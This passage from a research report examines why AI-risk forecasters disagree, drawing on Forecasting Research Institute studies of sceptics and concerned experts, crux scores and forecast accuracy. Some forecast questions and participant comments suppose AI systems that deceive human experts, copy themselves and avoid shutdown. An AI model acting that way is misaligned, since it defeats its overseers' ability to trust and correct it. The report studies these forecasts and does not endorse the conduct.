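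Recording people's views before and after they join an organization would help a great deal, but researchers would also have to track those who leave. If five of ten colleagues give a fast takeoff 80% and the other five give it 40%, the resignation of three from the second group raises the average from 60% to about 69% without anyone changing their mind. Views can also change across the whole field after an impressive new model, so the study would need to compare new employees with people who took jobs elsewhere or took none.

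Applicants who only just missed getting a job would make a good comparison group, because they were probably similar to the people who got one and had much the same reasons to apply. If both groups gave their views when they applied and again two years later, a difference that appeared only in the second set of answers would be fairly good evidence that the employer had influenced its staff. The comparison would miss any influence before the application. Someone who had spent a year reading Open Philanthropy's reports to prepare for an interview might already have adopted its staff's views.

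Some of this information may already exist. Users attached their names to forecasts in Amandango's 2020 exercise, and some may have taken jobs in the field since. If they were willing to answer the same questions again, their new answers on takeoff speed and polarity could be compared with the ones they gave before taking those jobs. But people who post forecasts under their own names may be unusually independent, so this comparison would probably understate how much employers influence everyone else.

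Even clear evidence of influence wouldn't show that people had deferred. A new employee might change her mind about takeoff because her colleagues showed her a good argument she hadn't heard. An experiment could distinguish deference from persuasion by argument. One of Clarke's commenters proposed asking people for their probability of some claim, telling them what someone else thinks, and asking again. The experimenters could tell one group only that Christiano, say, considers a fast takeoff unlikely, give a second group his argument without his name, and tell a third nothing. Compared with the third group, any extra change in the first would come from trust in Christiano, and any in the second from his argument, unless people recognised it as his, which many researchers in this field probably would.

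If probabilities have a standard deviation of 20 points, the experiment would need about 63 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 10 points. Using everyone's first answer as a baseline could reduce this to about 23 per group, if first and second answers correlate at about 0.8. That would be 69 people in total, slightly fewer than answered the 2020 survey.

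## What happens when people who disagree exchange arguments

Weeks of exchanging arguments should bring the camps closer together if they exist because their members have never properly considered each other's arguments, but should change little if they rest on deeper assumptions or loyalty to colleagues. Field's respondents hardly changed their views after short readings, but five minutes with one text is a weak test. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has run two much longer tests.

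Both studies grouped people by profession or by how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was, not by their views on takeoff, polarity or deception. Most of the sceptics weren't AI risk researchers, and Christiano and Yudkowsky would probably both have been in the concerned group. The results therefore apply to the fast-takeoff and slow-takeoff camps only by analogy.

### The persuasion tournament

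From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants were rewarded for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so they had a motive to argue well and to listen.

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much, according to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024).

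Some readers doubted that this was a fair test. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months discussing them alongside a dozen other questions wasn't enough to absorb them. One participant didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. The institute designed its second project partly to answer these objections.

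### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

Rosenberg and colleagues brought 22 people together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons. For the concerned group, the team wanted people likely to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. It began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, then searched more widely for safety researchers and for generalists who knew about AI. So this group was recruited partly through the network of one of the two alleged lineages.

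The sceptics read Karnofsky's essays on AI beforehand. Participants then argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each also had a call with someone from the other group, in which the pair summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

At the start and the end, everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years:

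| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from about 25 percentage points to about 20. Measured in log odds, it shrank by only 8%. On that scale, going from 0.1% to 0.2% counts as much as going from 25% to 40%.

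Even this change may owe little to the exchange. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six credited how policymakers and the public had begun to respond to AI risk. Only one of the six cited something that sounds like an argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. The project had no comparison group of concerned experts who followed the same news without talking to sceptics, so we can't tell how much the talking contributed.

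Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap that remained. In a survey afterwards, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched the other side's own account. Concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard, and sceptics knew that the concerned group thought nobody had a reliable way to align AI.

### How the team scored cruxes

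Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them events that might happen by 2030. The team turned the most promising into 33 questions that took ten minutes each and four that took about an hour. For each event, participants estimated how likely it was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The team then worked out how likely participants must think a catastrophe would be if the event didn't happen.

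One score measured how much a person should expect the answer to a crux question to change their own estimate, and another measured how much two people should expect it to change the gap between their estimates. The best crux on the second score was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the wild.

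The team illustrates the score with a sceptic and a concerned participant, under the aliases Blake and Yael:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe at the start | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

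Combining 15% and 31.5% gives about a 22% chance of a positive finding. The expected gap is then

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

which is about one point less than at the start, or 5% of the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues report 5.35%, using a logarithmic measure.

The 5% depends on whose forecast about METR is right. If Blake's 15% is right, the expected gap is 20.9 points. If Yael's 31.5% is right, it is 22.7 points, the same as at the start. This follows because a consistent person can't expect evidence to move her estimate in a particular direction. If Yael will be more worried than Blake whatever happens, a question can narrow their expected gap only to the extent that they disagree about its answer. The score therefore measures how much of their dispute depends on one event before 2030, not how stubborn they are.

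Evidently, no single such event explained most of the dispute. Several events together might have explained more, but the team didn't ask what people would think if two or more of them happened. Their effects can't simply be added up, because an AI that can copy itself and evade shutdown can probably also do other things on the list.

### Agreement about AI, disagreement about evidence

Both the sceptics and the concerned participants expected AI to become powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The groups differed over when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median of 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 among the concerned participants.

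The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics put the chance of at least one of a set of bad outcomes from AI at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. The concerned group placed most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs over the whole period.

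Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that part of the disagreement was about worldviews broader than AI. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants thought history offers few useful precedents for minds more capable than ours, apart from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that humans would survive alongside something much smarter.

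One concerned participant said the two sides multiply the probabilities of different chains of events. Sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants list the things that must go right for it to survive. If each list has four independent items, each with a 50% chance, the sceptics' method gives a 6% chance of catastrophe and the concerned participants' method gives 94%. People who agreed on how uncertain every step was could therefore still end up at opposite extremes, and more facts about any one step would do little to resolve their disagreement.

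The debates over takeoff show a similar contrast. Hanson relied mainly on historical precedent, while Yudkowsky relied on how brains and processors work. If this difference is the real source of their disagreement, it would explain why exchanging more arguments about takeoff achieves so little. But this is a guess, because nobody has asked the two takeoff camps to do what Rosenberg's participants did.

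### Short-run forecasts and who was more accurate

In Rosenberg's project, the two groups made similar forecasts about some useful AI abilities. On the question about AI coding, the median chance was 65% among the concerned and 70% among the sceptics, and the sceptics gave AI a higher chance of solving new mathematical problems (20% against 10%). The groups disagreed more about dangerous abilities, with the median concerned participant giving the METR finding a 25% chance and the median sceptic giving it 1%.

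By mid-2025, 38 of the earlier tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares superforecasters with domain experts, who were on average more worried about AI. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Across three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. For gold-medal performance at the Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

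The experts' forecasts about AI were more accurate. The Olympiad result alone favours them by almost four to one. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives about 65 to one, but that is far too high because the same general advance in AI led to all four.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The experts also expected cheaper green hydrogen and more carbon capture than the superforecasters did, and were less accurate on those questions. They may simply have expected technology to move faster, which was right for AI and wrong for climate technology, though the experts on the two subjects were presumably different people.

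The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero. But this was a poor test of who understands AI, because many of the 38 questions were about rare events that didn't happen or figures that change slowly. A rule that predicted no change beat the typical individual forecaster. Someone could do well on such questions by expecting little to happen, but the same habit would have led them to forecast the AI benchmarks badly.

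The institute now runs a larger exercise in which 339 experts make forecasts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes roughly half of the variance in their forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. Even if all the disagreement came from two equal-sized camps, with complete agreement within each camp, their centres would be only two standard deviations apart, measured by a typical member's own uncertainty. If each expert's forecast were bell-shaped, the pooled curve would still have a single, flat-topped peak. Each camp would consider the other's best guess rather unlikely but not absurd.

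The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, and people in industry and policy when the panel began. In the spring of 2026, the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that, over the previous nine months, experts and superforecasters had both come to expect a larger impact from AI. Similar groups had argued for months in 2022 without converging, but as AI advanced, these two moved in the same direction.

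These comparisons group people by profession and forecasting record, not by outlook. The panel could support a comparison by outlook, because its surveys have since covered AI catastrophe as well as progress. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute also says it looks forward to learning what the most accurate forecasters believe about other topics.

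### Why the gap stayed open

Different priors could explain the result even if nobody reasoned badly. If two people start at 0.1% and 25%, and both correctly double their odds on seeing the same evidence, they end up at 0.2% and 40%, further apart in percentage points than before. Bringing the first person up to 25% would take evidence that multiplied their odds by 333, which is more than eight doublings. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that discussion didn't give participants much new evidence about what AI will do. The explanation based on priors seems right but incomplete, because it leaves out where the priors came from. One possible source is the people each participant spends time with.

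Another possibility is that the claims are too remote to test. Nobody has a record of accurate forecasts about 2100, so neither side had ever had to abandon its method because it failed. Participants also had trouble predicting what would change their minds. One question was whether AI would cause two deadly incidents by 2030, the second worse than the first. When the concerned group spent ten minutes on it, their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe if the incidents happened was 37%. When they spent about an hour on it, the median was 17%, lower than their estimate if the incidents didn't happen. Concerned participants also tended to say that particular policies would barely change their estimates, but some then lowered those estimates because politicians had started paying attention. Events in the next few years may therefore narrow the gap by more or by less than the crux scores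 suggest.

Loyalty to one's own group is harder to rule out. Among events that could happen by 2030, the most informative for each group was a change of mind by people like themselves. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would come to put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five alignment researchers (Christiano, Soares, Nanda, Ngo and Shah) would say they had halved their estimates of the risk. The median sceptic wouldn't have changed their estimate on hearing that the researchers had done so. If the researchers didn't halve their estimates, concerned participants would become more worried and most sceptics wouldn't react, so this was the question most likely to widen the gap.

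Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were probably treating a trusted person's change of mind as a sign that important evidence had appeared. Such deference would differ from loyalty and can be sensible. But a loyal group would give the same answers, and the team left distinguishing the two for later work. The list of five researchers includes both Christiano and Soares of MIRI, so it also can't show whether concerned participants trusted one lineage more than the other.

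Lack of time looks like the weakest explanation, because the sceptics spent more than twice as long on the project as the concerned group and changed their views less. But participants chose their own hours, and 80 hours is short compared with the years some researchers have spent on the subject. Rosenberg and colleagues wonder whether a longer project with in-person meetings would do better.

The choice of participants may matter more than the time they had. The sceptics had already been through the tournament, where others tried to persuade them. Anyone those arguments had moved well above 1% wouldn't have qualified for the second project. The sceptics who did qualify had probably resisted the case once already, so newcomers might have been easier to persuade.

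### What the project measured about takeoff and deception

Four of the questions come close to this report's variables. None of them was about polarity. The figures are medians:

| Event, by 2030 unless stated | Nearest variable | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Catastrophe if it happens / if not: concerned | Catastrophe if it happens / if not: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The computing needed for top performance in a major area of AI falls a hundredfold within a month | Takeoff | 15% | 2% | 32% / 23% | 0.30% / 0.10% |
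| An AI, unasked, writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI software | Takeoff | 10% | 2% | 30% / 21% | 0.21% / 0.10% |
| World output grows by more than 15% in one year, by 2070 | Takeoff | 43% | 2% | 26% / 20% | 0.50% / 0.10% |
| A large model shows that it can deceive human experts for a sustained period | Deception | 15% | 5% | 18% / 21% | 0.22% / 0.10% |

The concerned group thought both sudden progress and deception more likely than the sceptics did, so beliefs about takeoff and deception would tend to correlate in a sample that combined the two groups. But the team chose the groups for their opposite views on risk, so this would be little evidence of a correlation among researchers who are all worried. The team has published its data, and anyone could calculate the correlation within the concerned group. But only seven or eight members of that group answered the short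 questions, which is enough to detect only a very strong relationship.

The medians for deception are also misleading. Five of the seven concerned participants who answered would have become more worried after a demonstration, but the medians make the group look reassured. The middle figures seem to come from one participant who would have become slightly less worried. Some concerned participants reasoned similarly about METR, because evaluators who catch dangerous abilities by 2030 are at least doing their job.

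In their comments, participants disagreed about deception more than the named debaters did. One sceptic argued that any AI short of superintelligence would be bad at deceiving people and get caught, and that deception would use up resources and make the AI perform worse. A concerned participant said that 95% of his worry came from two unsolved problems, deceptive alignment and the difficulty of supervising AI more capable than its supervisors. Views on deception may therefore divide people by whether they worry about AI rather than by how fast they expect takeoff to be.

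One comment connects takeoff to polarity. When asked for the sceptics' best arguments, a concerned participant wrote that if progress is continuous, a misaligned AI might face many others that are nearly as capable and have an interest in stopping it. Ngo had raised a similar objection to Christiano's 2019 essay. The participant evidently understood this argument but still belonged to the concerned group.

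Rosenberg and colleagues found so much disagreement about cruxes within each group that they thought they were measuring many sets of views rather than two. The clearest example is the question about growth. The lowest answer in the concerned group was 15% and the highest among the sceptics was 11.2%, so the groups didn't overlap. But of the eleven concerned participants, five said such growth would make them more worried about catastrophe, and six said less worried.
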